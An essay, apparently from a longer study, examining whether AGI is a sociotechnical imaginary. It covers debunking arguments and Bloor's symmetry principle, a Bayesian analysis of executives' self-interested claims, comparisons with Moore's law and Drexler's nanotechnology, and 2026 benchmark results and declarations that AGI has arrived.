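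Two public statements offer a test of whether warnings about AI serve the companies' interests. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action by any company, and Altman signed it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both statements, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the second.

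O'Sullivan's theory fits the first statement well, because a general warning required nothing of the companies and made their leaders look responsible. It fits the second poorly, because a ban would have prevented the companies from reaching their stated goal, and the requirement of public support would have given ordinary citizens a veto that experts could not override. The 2025 statement still presented superintelligence as something companies might soon build, which may have made their promises more believable, but this side effect would not be evidence of the statement's purpose.

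The resignations of autumn 2026 are a second test. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", Sinha reports. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. On October 8, Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

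If warnings mainly gave the companies authority, people who believed the warnings would have little reason to leave and condemn their employers. Following Bengio's advice would also remove the "moral cover" that O'Sullivan says safety teams provide. But Sinha complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the debate about AI that month, and names Coxon's resignation as one of the triggers. Coxon may therefore have damaged Anthropic's reputation while strengthening public belief in the power of its technology.

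A few resignations can't show what most safety researchers think. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, and he was still working there. He and Coxon appear to share much of the premise but disagree about how someone who believes it should act.

The tests support a limited version of the critics' claim. Many advocates and builders believe that AGI is near and powerful, and a warning can spread that belief whatever its author intends. But advocates who want a halt do not share the builders' vision. MIRI proposes that states give up a technological race, monitor one another's hardware and decide together when research may resume, a social order quite unlike the one the companies envision. Its proposals give much less detail about what people would do with the time they gained.

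### The critics' own vision

Critics of AGI have visions too, and O'Sullivan is open about his. Under the heading "Alternative Imaginaries", he describes Indigenous groups that believe communities should govern their data together, including Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand and Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre. He also praises unions that negotiate over workplace algorithms and technologists who design small, low-power systems for local use. He imagines public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources, and citizens' assemblies with real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition.

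This vision meets parts of Jasanoff's definition that the AGI vision meets only weakly. It has a clear picture of social order, including who decides and who benefits, and some institutions already support parts of it. Whether it is held collectively is less clear. O'Sullivan writes that these projects share an understanding of intelligence as bound to relationships and places, but he doesn't show that a union negotiator and an Indigenous data council would both recognize this view as their own. Scholars who doubt that "AGI" names a single vision should have the same doubt about this one.

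O'Sullivan objects when executives describe progress as a natural force, but he does a little of the same when he writes that nothing about the technological future is inevitable except "further technological change". A community that wanted to stop changing its technology could object to that. Oldenburg and Papyshev's pragmatism is also a vision. In their good society, public forums study the effects of AI and gradually work out what the public good is, which assumes that the effects will appear in time for people to respond.

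Scholars who ask what AI executives gain from talk of superintelligence can also be asked what they gain from criticizing it. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 complaint by Vinsel that researchers who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest fashionable invention, even when hardly anyone uses it yet, and neglect the technologies that cause harm now. An article on the website of 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, asks STS researchers to recognize "the hype machine inside us" and questions whether they have the right places to challenge exaggerated claims. Scholars who write about AGI as an imaginary would have fewer readers without the public's fascination with AGI.

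## Whether calling AGI an imaginary implies that it is false

Calling AGI an imaginary doesn't imply that nobody will ever build it. Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept to study nuclear reactors that were already producing electricity. Some people who write about the AGI vision do consider it false or empty, while others study it without taking a position. Both groups often use the same vocabulary, so readers have to check what each writer is claiming.

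### Explaining a vision, setting its truth aside and exposing it

The most neutral use of the concept is to explain how people come to share a vision and how it affects what they do. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach to AI. It is concerned with "imaginaries shared by groups of people" and lets researchers choose the group, such as a nation, a religion or an age group. If a historian traced the idea of AGI this way through speeches, budgets and laws, her findings would hold whether or not anyone ever built AGI.

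Barkett sets aside "whether the projections are accurate" because he thinks it is more important to ask which institutions would let outsiders challenge them. "The point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong", he writes near the end of his study. Even if both turned out to be right, he could still object that two executives had described everyone's future without asking anyone else what they wanted.

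Other writers want to expose the vision as a mistake. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are among the best known. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call AGI a "vague signifier" that "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". They think it helps executives collect private and public money without having to account for it. They advise readers who hear someone talk about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker is "interested in papering over".

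In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) calls a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Heaven compares belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy theory, but admits that the analogy isn't perfect. As Guillaud (2025) summarizes Heaven's view in *Intelligence artificielle générale*, a conspiracy theory needs a story flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of rescue from the horrors of this world.

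Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace what they see as wrong with the vision of AGI to its origins. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about their 2024 paper published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. ("TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.) Gebru and Torres argue in the paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the values behind much of this goal are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They argue that many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movements that want AGI.

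A single text can combine several of these approaches. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that hype exists "suspended between truth and falsity", which suggests he means to leave the matter open. But in his abstract he describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, while in his introduction he says only that its feasibility is controversial. His account of how deep hype attracts investment includes no technical argument that AGI is infeasible, so a reader can accept the account without accepting that claim.

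The choice also affects what scholars think is worth studying. In 4S's *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, Dawn Nafus counted 1,389 presentations and other events at the society's Seattle meeting and found that 329 of them, or 24 percent, were squarely about AI. She considers this far too many for a subject with many aspects that critics have "credibly framed as a con". She argues that a con should be resisted but doesn't necessarily raise interesting research questions. Someone who only wants to explain the vision could reply that a con with this much money behind it would be well worth explaining. Even so, Nafus's advice on how to divide a discipline's time depends partly on how much of AI is a con, so STS scholars can't always avoid the question of truth either.

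### Undefined, unbuilt and false

Hanna and Bender say that AGI refers to no particular technology, which is not quite the same as saying that predictions about it are false. If "AGI" has no settled meaning, nobody can say what would make "AGI is near" true, so nobody can show that it is false. They illustrate this with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of what his company was trying to build.

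The criticism that "AGI" is vague is serious, but a speaker can answer it by being more specific. "By 2030, AI will do 80 percent of my current work" is fairly clear, and Anthropic's researchers asked people whether they believed it. A critic who thinks such a statement is false needs evidence about AI and jobs, because the vagueness of "AGI" doesn't count against a statement that avoids the word.

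In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) makes a similar argument about the broader term "AI". She says it has been a marketing term since its first use in the 1950s, when John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would unite their diverse projects and appeal to a funder. She argues that people still apply it to unrelated systems, such as programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or translate, and that the shared name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Her argument is a good reason to ask which system someone means, but it is weaker for the models that European law calls general-purpose, because a single model can translate, write code and answer questions about proteins.

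Some critics object instead that AGI doesn't exist. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven in October 2025 that this distinguishes it from earlier "next big things" such as computers and the internet. By September 2026, according to Monroe's *The AGI Inquisition* (2026), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman were both saying that the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had brought the world into the age of AGI. Monroe calls AGI a "meta marketing term".

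Vallor and the two executives may be using different definitions, in which case both sides could be right. Even if nobody has built AGI, it doesn't follow that nobody will. Nuclear reactors did not exist in 1940, but the first one was running by the end of 1942.

### Bloor's symmetry principle

Most writers who try to debunk the AGI vision also explain where it came from, and they tend to treat the explanation as part of the case against it. STS has had a rule against this since 1976, when David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, set it out as part of what he called the "strong programme" in the sociology of knowledge.

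The lecture slides *The 'strong programme' and scientific anti-realism* quote the programme's four requirements. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, and they should be impartial, explaining both true and false ones. They should be symmetrical, so that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". They should also be reflexive, applying the same methods to sociology itself.

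Bloor was arguing against what he called the "sociology of error", scholars' common habit of giving social explanations only for beliefs they considered mistaken. A historian might attribute belief in phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals character, to its supporters' prejudices, but attribute belief in germ theory to the evidence alone. Yet the scientists who accepted germ theory also had patrons, rivals and careers. Bloor wanted historians to examine these influences in both cases, along with the evidence each group thought it had.

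Finding a social cause for a belief can't show that the belief is false if true beliefs have social causes too. A sociologist may discover that people believe in AGI partly because their colleagues do and their salaries depend on it. That would explain something about their belief, but partly similar reasons lead many people to believe, correctly, that vaccines work.

Critics have often taken symmetry to mean that all beliefs are equally good. Bloor rejected this reading in *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007). He said that he had asked for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and that the principle assumes that they differ. He also denied ever holding that evidence has no influence on scientists. His 1976 requirements explicitly allow for causes other than social ones. A symmetrical study would therefore consider both test results and salaries as possible causes of belief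 in AGI, and of disbelief.

The reflexivity requirement applies to critics of AGI, including Torres. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) asks journalists to learn where the ideas behind the race to superintelligence came from, and mentions having belonged to the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019. Torres offers this history as a sign of direct knowledge, but a hostile reader could attribute the criticism to a former member's resentment. Direct knowledge or resentment might help explain why Torres writes about the subject, but neither can show whether Torres is right.

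Symmetry is a rule about how to explain beliefs, and it gives little guidance on which ones to accept. "Social cause" also covers very different influences. A chemist who trusts a result because three rival laboratories repeated it has a social reason for her belief, and so does an employee who believes whatever the boss says. Relying on independent replication usually leads people toward the truth, while deferring to a boss does so only if the boss happens to be right. Philosophers who study debunking arguments have tried to say exactly when the cause of a belief should make people doubt it.

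### The debunking argument

A debunking argument criticizes a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments a simple form, with one premise about what causes the belief and another about whether that cause leads people toward the truth. Applied to AGI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People believe that AGI is near because of social causes, such as money, careers and the communities they belong to.
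2. Those causes would have produced the same belief whether or not AGI was near.
3. Therefore, these people's belief that AGI is near is unjustified.

Kahane calls a cause like this "off track". His clearest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. The coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was, so once she realizes how she formed the belief, she has no reason to keep it. Self-interest and affection can have a similar effect. A mother who would admire her son whatever he did is a poor judge of whether he has behaved well.

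The conclusion is about the people who hold the belief, not about AGI. The coin-flipper's method gives her no reason to believe that it is raining in Paris, but it may still be raining there. Kahane says that a debunking argument alone can't show that a belief is false or justify believing the opposite.

Concluding that a belief is false just because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, which confuses what caused a belief with the reasons for it. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that this led to his ideas about alienation. Even if it did, readers would still have to examine the reasons he gave for those ideas, because the disease might merely have drawn his attention to something real.

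The origin of a claim can be a good reason to doubt it. It is reasonable to distrust a witness who was paid to testify, and someone who formed a belief by flipping a coin should give it up. Hanna and Bender's question about what people are "papering over" is useful if it leads readers to look for evidence from someone with less at stake, but treating the answer as proof that AGI is not coming would be a fallacy.

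### Whether social causes explain the belief

The first premise requires more than a social cause, since nearly every belief has one. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician. His limited musical talent then partly explains why he believed in relativity, but it gives nobody a reason to doubt the theory. A debunking argument succeeds only if the off-track cause explains the belief so completely that evidence played no real part in it.

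The premise is also hard to assess for people in general. An engineer may have joined an AI company because she read Nick Bostrom at university, then come to expect AGI soon because of what she saw the models do. The models' performance would explain her belief, and her reading would explain only why she was there to see it. A friend of hers might have held the belief first and looked for evidence afterward. That wouldn't necessarily count against him either, since Kahane allows that someone can adopt a belief for bad reasons and later hold it for good ones, but accepting only the evidence he liked would.

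Selection explains a group's agreement better than it explains any one member's belief. Kahane mentions an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Most professional philosophers agree that people would have good reason to refuse a machine that gave them any pleasant experience they wanted, and take this as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. But many undergraduates are not convinced, and Mulgan suspects that few of them become philosophers. Recruitment likewise makes agreement among Anthropic's staff weak evidence of what is coming. Each employee may still have good reasons for their belief, and outsiders can ask to hear them.

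Gebru and Torres ask why so many people treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal, so their history is about what people want rather than whether AGI is near. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their evidence about where the goal came from and who has funded it. That evidence could be complete and correct without affecting how near AGI is, because an engineer with terrible motives may still know how to build a machine. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts that when an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length before saying yes. The story may reveal something about Thiel's values, but it isn't evidence about how capable AI will be in 2030.

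The history of a belief counts more against a value judgment than against a prediction. Most of Kahane's article is about moral beliefs, where people eventually run out of reasons and rely on intuition. If someone feels that superhuman minds ought to replace ordinary ones but can't explain why, it is relevant that the feeling comes from a movement that ranked people by intelligence. But many people want AGI for ordinary reasons, such as curing a sick relative, and the history of eugenics hardly weakens those reasons.

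Gebru and Torres also argue in their abstract that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, because they know what it is supposed to do, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. A developer might reply that companies test particular models and never "AGI" as such. This dispute is about engineering and doesn't depend on where the idea of AGI came from.

### Whether the causes would operate anyway

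The second premise depends on what people would have believed if AGI had been further away. Nobody can observe that directly, but AI progressed slowly during some periods when the social causes were already present. In her article on AI, Bender describes two funding cuts that were part of what researchers call "AI winters". American agencies reduced their support after a critical report in 1966, and British agencies did the same after another in 1973. Both reports noted great enthusiasm and disappointing results.

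AI researchers had as much incentive to make large promises after these reports as before, but their funders were no longer willing to pay. This counts against the idea that social causes sustain belief in AI regardless of results. Bender's account of the episode as overpromising is also true. The American agencies took about ten years to react, so belief in AI can evidently survive for some time without good evidence.

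Disappointing results are also better evidence about how near AGI is than good ones. A program's failure to translate a newspaper in 1966 was a clear sign that AGI was not near, but a program's success today is a weaker sign that it is near, since a technology can improve for years and then stall. Investors who respond quickly to sales and test scores may therefore be well informed about current AI and still be wrong about AGI.

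The premise is more plausible for company leaders. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, writes that the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close was a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. A company seeking investors has a strong reason to make this claim whether or not it is true. Maréchal calls the underlying beliefs "cult-like". But a sales pitch is evidence of what a company wants investors to believe, and its executives may privately be more doubtful or more convinced.

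Executives do change what they say about AGI. Altman dismissed the term in August 2025, a year before he announced the age of AGI. He may have changed his mind because the models improved, but in the meantime OpenAI and Microsoft also dropped the AGI clause from their contract. Evidence and interests explain the change in his statements about equally well.

Heaven's comparison with conspiracy theories supports the premise better than any list of financial interests. If believers respond to each failed prediction by choosing a later date or a looser definition, their belief doesn't depend much on what happens. Researchers can test this by checking whether individuals who predicted AGI by a certain year became less confident when it didn't arrive. The comparison works less well for hidden truths, because AI companies advertise their beliefs and sell the products that are supposed to support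 them.

### What interested testimony is worth

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers can show what happens to an estimate when the people who support it have an interest in being believed.

Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI is near, by some definition she finds clear. She then hears AI executives say that it is. She believes that they would say so with probability 0.95 if it were near, and with probability 0.90 if it were not, because it helps them to raise money in both cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new estimate:

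(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915, or about 31 percent.

The announcement hardly affects her estimate, because she expected to hear it whether or not AGI was near. It also gives her no reason to go below 30 percent, which would make sense only if she thought executives were more likely to say that AGI is near when it is not. A motive to exaggerate makes their word very weak evidence that AGI is near, but it doesn't make it evidence against that claim.

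The next day she learns of independent evidence, such as a test by researchers who gain nothing from the result. If this evidence is four times as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't, it would have raised her estimate from 30 percent to about 63 percent.

| What she learns, starting from 30 percent | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives say that AGI is near | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 31% |
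| Executives do not say so | 0.05 | 0.10 | about 18% |
| Independent evidence supports it | 0.40 | 0.10 | about 63% |

She would learn more from the executives' silence than from their announcement. They have so much to gain from saying that AGI is near that, if they declined to say it, she would have good reason to suspect that it isn't.

She might also wonder whether many announcements are stronger evidence than one. Ten executives, each with the same slight tendency to tell the truth, would raise her estimate from 30 to about 42 percent if they spoke independently. But they compete for the same investors and listen to one another, so the tenth announcement adds much less than the first.

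A debunking argument can properly lower someone's estimate if that person has trusted the executives too much. A man who also began at 30 percent might treat their word as if it were the independent evidence and go up to 63 percent. When he learns about their interests, he should correct that mistake by going back down to about 31 percent, which is what the rest of his evidence supports.

The critics' best reply is to ask where the woman's 30 percent came from. If she has spent ten years reading predictions by people who make money from them, those predictions may already have strongly influenced her starting point. She would then have to work out what she would think without them, and her answer could be well below 30 percent. This is a fair demand, but it applies equally to someone who starts at 2 percent because everyone he respects has always laughed at the idea.

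### Debunking in both directions

Several critics apply the same reasoning to warnings about AI. Wallens (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that the technology industry's talk of a rogue AI apocalypse conceals reactionary political aims. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents the danger of extinction as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Both may be right about who benefits, but companies can benefit from the fear of a real danger, as fire insurers do.

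Wallens discusses chief executives alongside former employees of their companies who raise the alarm, but the calculation above suggests treating the two groups separately. A chief executive may have reason to describe the product as dangerously powerful whether or not it is. An employee who gives up a large salary to say the same thing has less to gain, so the warning deserves more weight. But a dramatic resignation can bring an audience and a new career, so the warning deserves less weight than it would if the employee had nothing to gain.

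Kahane notes that beliefs on both sides of a dispute can have causes unrelated to whether they are true. His main worry about debunking arguments in ethics is that they can't be limited to their intended targets. If a philosopher rejects a rival's moral intuitions because evolution produced them, she has the same reason to reject her own. Critics of AGI face a milder version of this problem. Bender and Hanna wrote a book called *The AI Con*, and many of the scholars who agree with them work in the same departments and read one another's papers. If facts like these were enough to discredit belief in AGI, they would also discredit disbelief in it.

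Once the interests on both sides cancel out, the arguments and the evidence remain, and someone who avoided the genetic fallacy would have started with those. Examining those interests is still worthwhile because it shows whose agreement should count for little.

### Whether policymakers can set truth aside

Barkett's approach avoids the genetic fallacy, but it doesn't address whether the predictions are accurate, which is what governments most need to know. Suppose a labor ministry must decide whether to retrain 100,000 translators and accountants. It should start now if AI will do most of their work within five years, but otherwise the program will waste money and push people out of good careers. The minister can't learn which to expect from an account of how executives gain authority from their essays.

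The writer Ozy Brennan makes a related complaint about Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan accepts that the label describes something real, because even opponents such as Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI research, share many assumptions. Brennan compares this to how a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan thinks Torres treats the movements as one ideology, when many people accept one part and reject the others.

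According to Brennan, the dispute between Torres and the longtermists "is about factual matters". Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry more about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. The two could have the same values, in which case studying where those values came from would not explain their disagreement. Brennan adds that philosophy plays almost no part in the dispute, which is probably an overstatement, since people who agree on a risk can still disagree about how much the living should sacrifice for people not yet born.

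STS scholars can reply that someone has to decide what to forecast, so forecasts are not simply facts. Following Mads Borup and colleagues, Barkett objects that figures such as Amodei's for how much AI could speed up biology "invite engagement on technical terms" and distract readers from asking whether the framework behind them is sound. People argue about whether the speed-up will be tenfold or a hundredfold, and forget to ask who chose the speed of discovery as the measure instead of the number of patients treated.

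The choice of measure also affects whose future counts. Barkett cites Amodei's projection that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's current income per person within a decade. That average could rise a great deal while most farmers stayed poor. The people it describes had no part in choosing it, and Barkett observes that they appear in the essays as beneficiaries and never as authors. A nurse in rural Kenya might prefer a forecast of when AI will help her read X-rays in a clinic where the power often fails. OpenAI's definition of AGI involves a similar choice, because "economically valuable work" excludes a parent's unpaid childcare.

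This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that policymakers can do without forecasts. Governments also make choices when they measure unemployment, such as whether to count people who have stopped looking for work. Each definition gives a different figure, but a statistician who has chosen one can still get the figure right or wrong. Similarly, the nurse's values explain why she asked about X-rays, but they won't determine when the clinic gets a system that works. A forecast can also influence investment and so change its own chances of coming true, which makes it harder to produce but doesn't make it less useful.

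Barkett can't set truth aside entirely either. His objection to naturalization assumes that AI could have developed differently. That is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on what other methods were available, who would have paid for them and whether rivals would have gone ahead anyway. If Amodei is right that powerful AI became almost inevitable with the transistor, then a forum that treats its arrival as a choice will spend its time on options that don't exist. If he is wrong, a forum that accepts his view will overlook real alternatives. The members of Barkett's forum would need some estimate of what is possible before deciding what they want, and they would have good reason not to rely for it on the executives whose authority they were examining.

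## Visions and forecasts checked against what happened

One way to estimate what is possible without relying on executives is to look at how earlier predictions turned out. The chip industry organized itself around a prediction called Moore's law, and engineers largely kept to its timetable for decades. The American government spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, partly because of a vision of molecular machines that nobody has built. People acted on both predictions, but only the first largely came true, so the money and effort behind AGI are weak evidence of whether it will come.

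### Moore's law

In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, calculated how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components made each one cheaper until the growing risk of a defect outweighed the savings. The most economical number rose every year as manufacturing improved. Moore drew a line through five data points and predicted that the number would keep doubling annually and reach 65,000 by 1975. In a history of Moore's law, Mollick (2006) calls this forecast quite accurate.

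In 1975 Moore revised his prediction to a doubling about every two years. Journalists later settled on 18 months, a figure that nobody Mollick spoke to could trace to a source. In Mollick's own data on memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the doubling time was 26 months. Over a decade, these versions of Moore's law lead to very different results.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
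|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 12 months | 1,024 times |
| Popular press | 18 months | about 100 times |
| Moore, 1975 | 24 months | 32 times |
| Mollick's memory chips | 26 months | about 25 times |

Versions of Moore's law measure different things. Moore counted components on a chip, journalists often meant speed, and Mollick counted transistors per square millimeter. Mollick concludes that the law looked accurate for its first twenty years largely because people kept replacing it. Its best-known graph also helped it look accurate. Moore had left out chips from 1965 to 1968 because none came close to what manufacturers could have produced. His business partner Robert Noyce reused the graph in popular articles in 1977 without explaining the gap.

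The industry began treating Moore's prediction as a timetable later than the popular story suggests. Speaking of his 1975 forecast, Moore told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." Until the late 1970s, if a few American companies delayed a new memory chip, the whole generation arrived late. Then Japanese companies, with help from a government research program, brought out the next generation on schedule, almost two years before most American companies, which had lost time on experimental techniques. After that, a company that fell behind could lose its market. If Moore remembered correctly, the 1965 forecast was not a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the industry met it before treating it as a target.

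Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed his law as a strategic tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law to the whole industry and set up the national and international roadmaps that fixed its pace. Moore was recalling events from thirty years earlier and may have been modest about his part in them. Mollick also thinks the roadmaps reinforced the pace later, so the disagreement is mostly about the early years.

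In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that the chip industry needed a shared target because making a chip takes many steps, and separate companies and laboratories supply the tools for each without seeing one another's plans. A shared schedule lets each of them prepare for a chip that doesn't exist yet. Even chief executives feel bound by the schedule because they believe everyone else is, which makes it an example of what van Lente describes as a promise turning into a requirement.

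The STS scholars Cornelis Disco and Barend van der Meulen argue that studying how engineers make chips cannot explain why Moore's law held, because it held as a result of people judging one another's work against it. That explains why companies kept spending, but not why the spending kept producing better chips. Companies once expected the standard method of printing circuits with light to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some paid for expensive replacements, but the old method kept working. Even a perfect description of what chip executives expected in 1980 might therefore have been a poor guide to what the technology would do.

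### Drexler's assemblers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described "assemblers", tiny robots that could copy themselves and build almost any material one atom at a time, and he expected them within a few decades. MIT Technology Review credits the word "nanotechnology" to Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese researcher who used it in 1974 for very precise machining.

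Researchers who already worked on small particles or thin coatings noticed the excitement, and Drexler recalls in a later edition of *Engines of Creation* that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. Politicians used language similar to Drexler's. According to The New Atlantis, one senator compared the technology to building a sculpture "atom by atom and molecule by molecule". *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) dates the passage of the National Nanotechnology Initiative to 2000. The initiative went on to spend billions of dollars.

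Almost none of the money went to assemblers. Years later, The New Atlantis reported that the government had not paid even for the basic exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blames a coalition of scientists who widened the word "nanotechnology" to cover anything with very small features. He argues that they used the appeal of the original vision but distrusted its promise and feared that its dangers would alarm the public.

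Drexler lost this dispute, so his account of the winners' motives needs some caution. Nanotechnology Now, which shares his hopes, says that the chemist Richard Smalley, a leading spokesman for the initiative, declared assemblers impossible in order to protect its funding. But Smalley also had chemical objections, which could be right even if he wanted to protect funding. One was that a robot's "fingers" would stick to the atoms they were meant to place.

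STS scholars can explain how the word "nanotechnology" brought together researchers with little in common, much as "membrane technology" did in the Netherlands, but they could not have said in 2000 whether molecular assemblers would work, and the question is still open. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that universities gave the idea little explicit attention, although related work on DNA and microscopes was active. Few people tried to build assemblers, so their absence is only weak evidence that they are impossible.

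In that respect AGI is more like Moore's law. AI companies have spent enormous sums making their models more general and capable, so a long failure would have been informative.

### AI's results and the charter's wording

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is probably the closest test of that. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, then counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

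The best AI therefore went from matching professionals on one project in forty to matching them on two in five in about thirteen months, which is still less than the "most" in the charter's definition. The index also measures whether the AI's work is as good as a person's, which is easier than outperforming the person. It covers only work that a freelancer can deliver by computer, so it leaves out other economically valuable work, such as plumbing and nursing. On this evidence AI has not met the charter's definition, but it is much closer than it was when most of the criticism of AGI appeared.

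Progress in mathematics was even faster. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. By September 2026, QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI.

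These results show how deep AI's abilities can go in one field. They show less about breadth, which the charter also requires, because very few people prove theorems for a living.

### Which criticisms the results overtake

Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in his 2025 abstract that AGI lacked "technical feasibility". Anyone who flatly says that AI can't meet the charter's definition now needs to explain what will stop its progress, although the results don't prove that AI will meet it. Will Douglas Heaven's description of AGI as a dream "unmoored from reality" is much less convincing now for the same reason. The AI Now Institute's view that AI is much weaker than its promoters claim is also much less convincing, at least for mathematics and a good deal of office work.

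Hanna and Bender's complaint that the term "AGI" is vague still holds, because no test score can settle what a word means. Belsunces Gonçalves's idea that promises of AGI are nearly impossible to check now looks half right, since researchers have measured whether a machine does freelance work but still can't check the promise of a transformed civilization.

His claims about power don't depend on whether AGI is feasible. He argues that deep hype weakens democratic oversight and casts private companies as the rightful stewards of humanity's technological future. A company can gain that authority from a real machine as easily as from an imaginary one, and probably more easily. Barkett's objection that executives describe everyone's future without asking anyone else doesn't depend on feasibility either. But better AI doesn't confirm these claims, because confirming them requires evidence about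 who made which decisions, which benchmarks don't measure.

Some critics hold that talk of AGI draws attention away from harm to workers. This argument was more convincing when AGI was remote. Once AI can match professionals on two in five freelance projects, discussing how far it will advance partly means discussing what will happen to workers.

### Declarations that AGI has arrived

In early 2026, before most of these results, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because then no human would qualify.

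The claim reached a much larger audience on September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

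When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was gone, so OpenAI could announce an AGI era without consequences under that contract. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was treating it as one.

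Four days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Huang would have had good reason to celebrate whether or not the model was AGI, so his announcement is weak evidence that it was.

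Sam Altman's position is less clear. Monroe counts him among those who announced the age of AGI, but Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) attributes the launch announcement to Brockman. It also quotes Altman calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a recent podcast.

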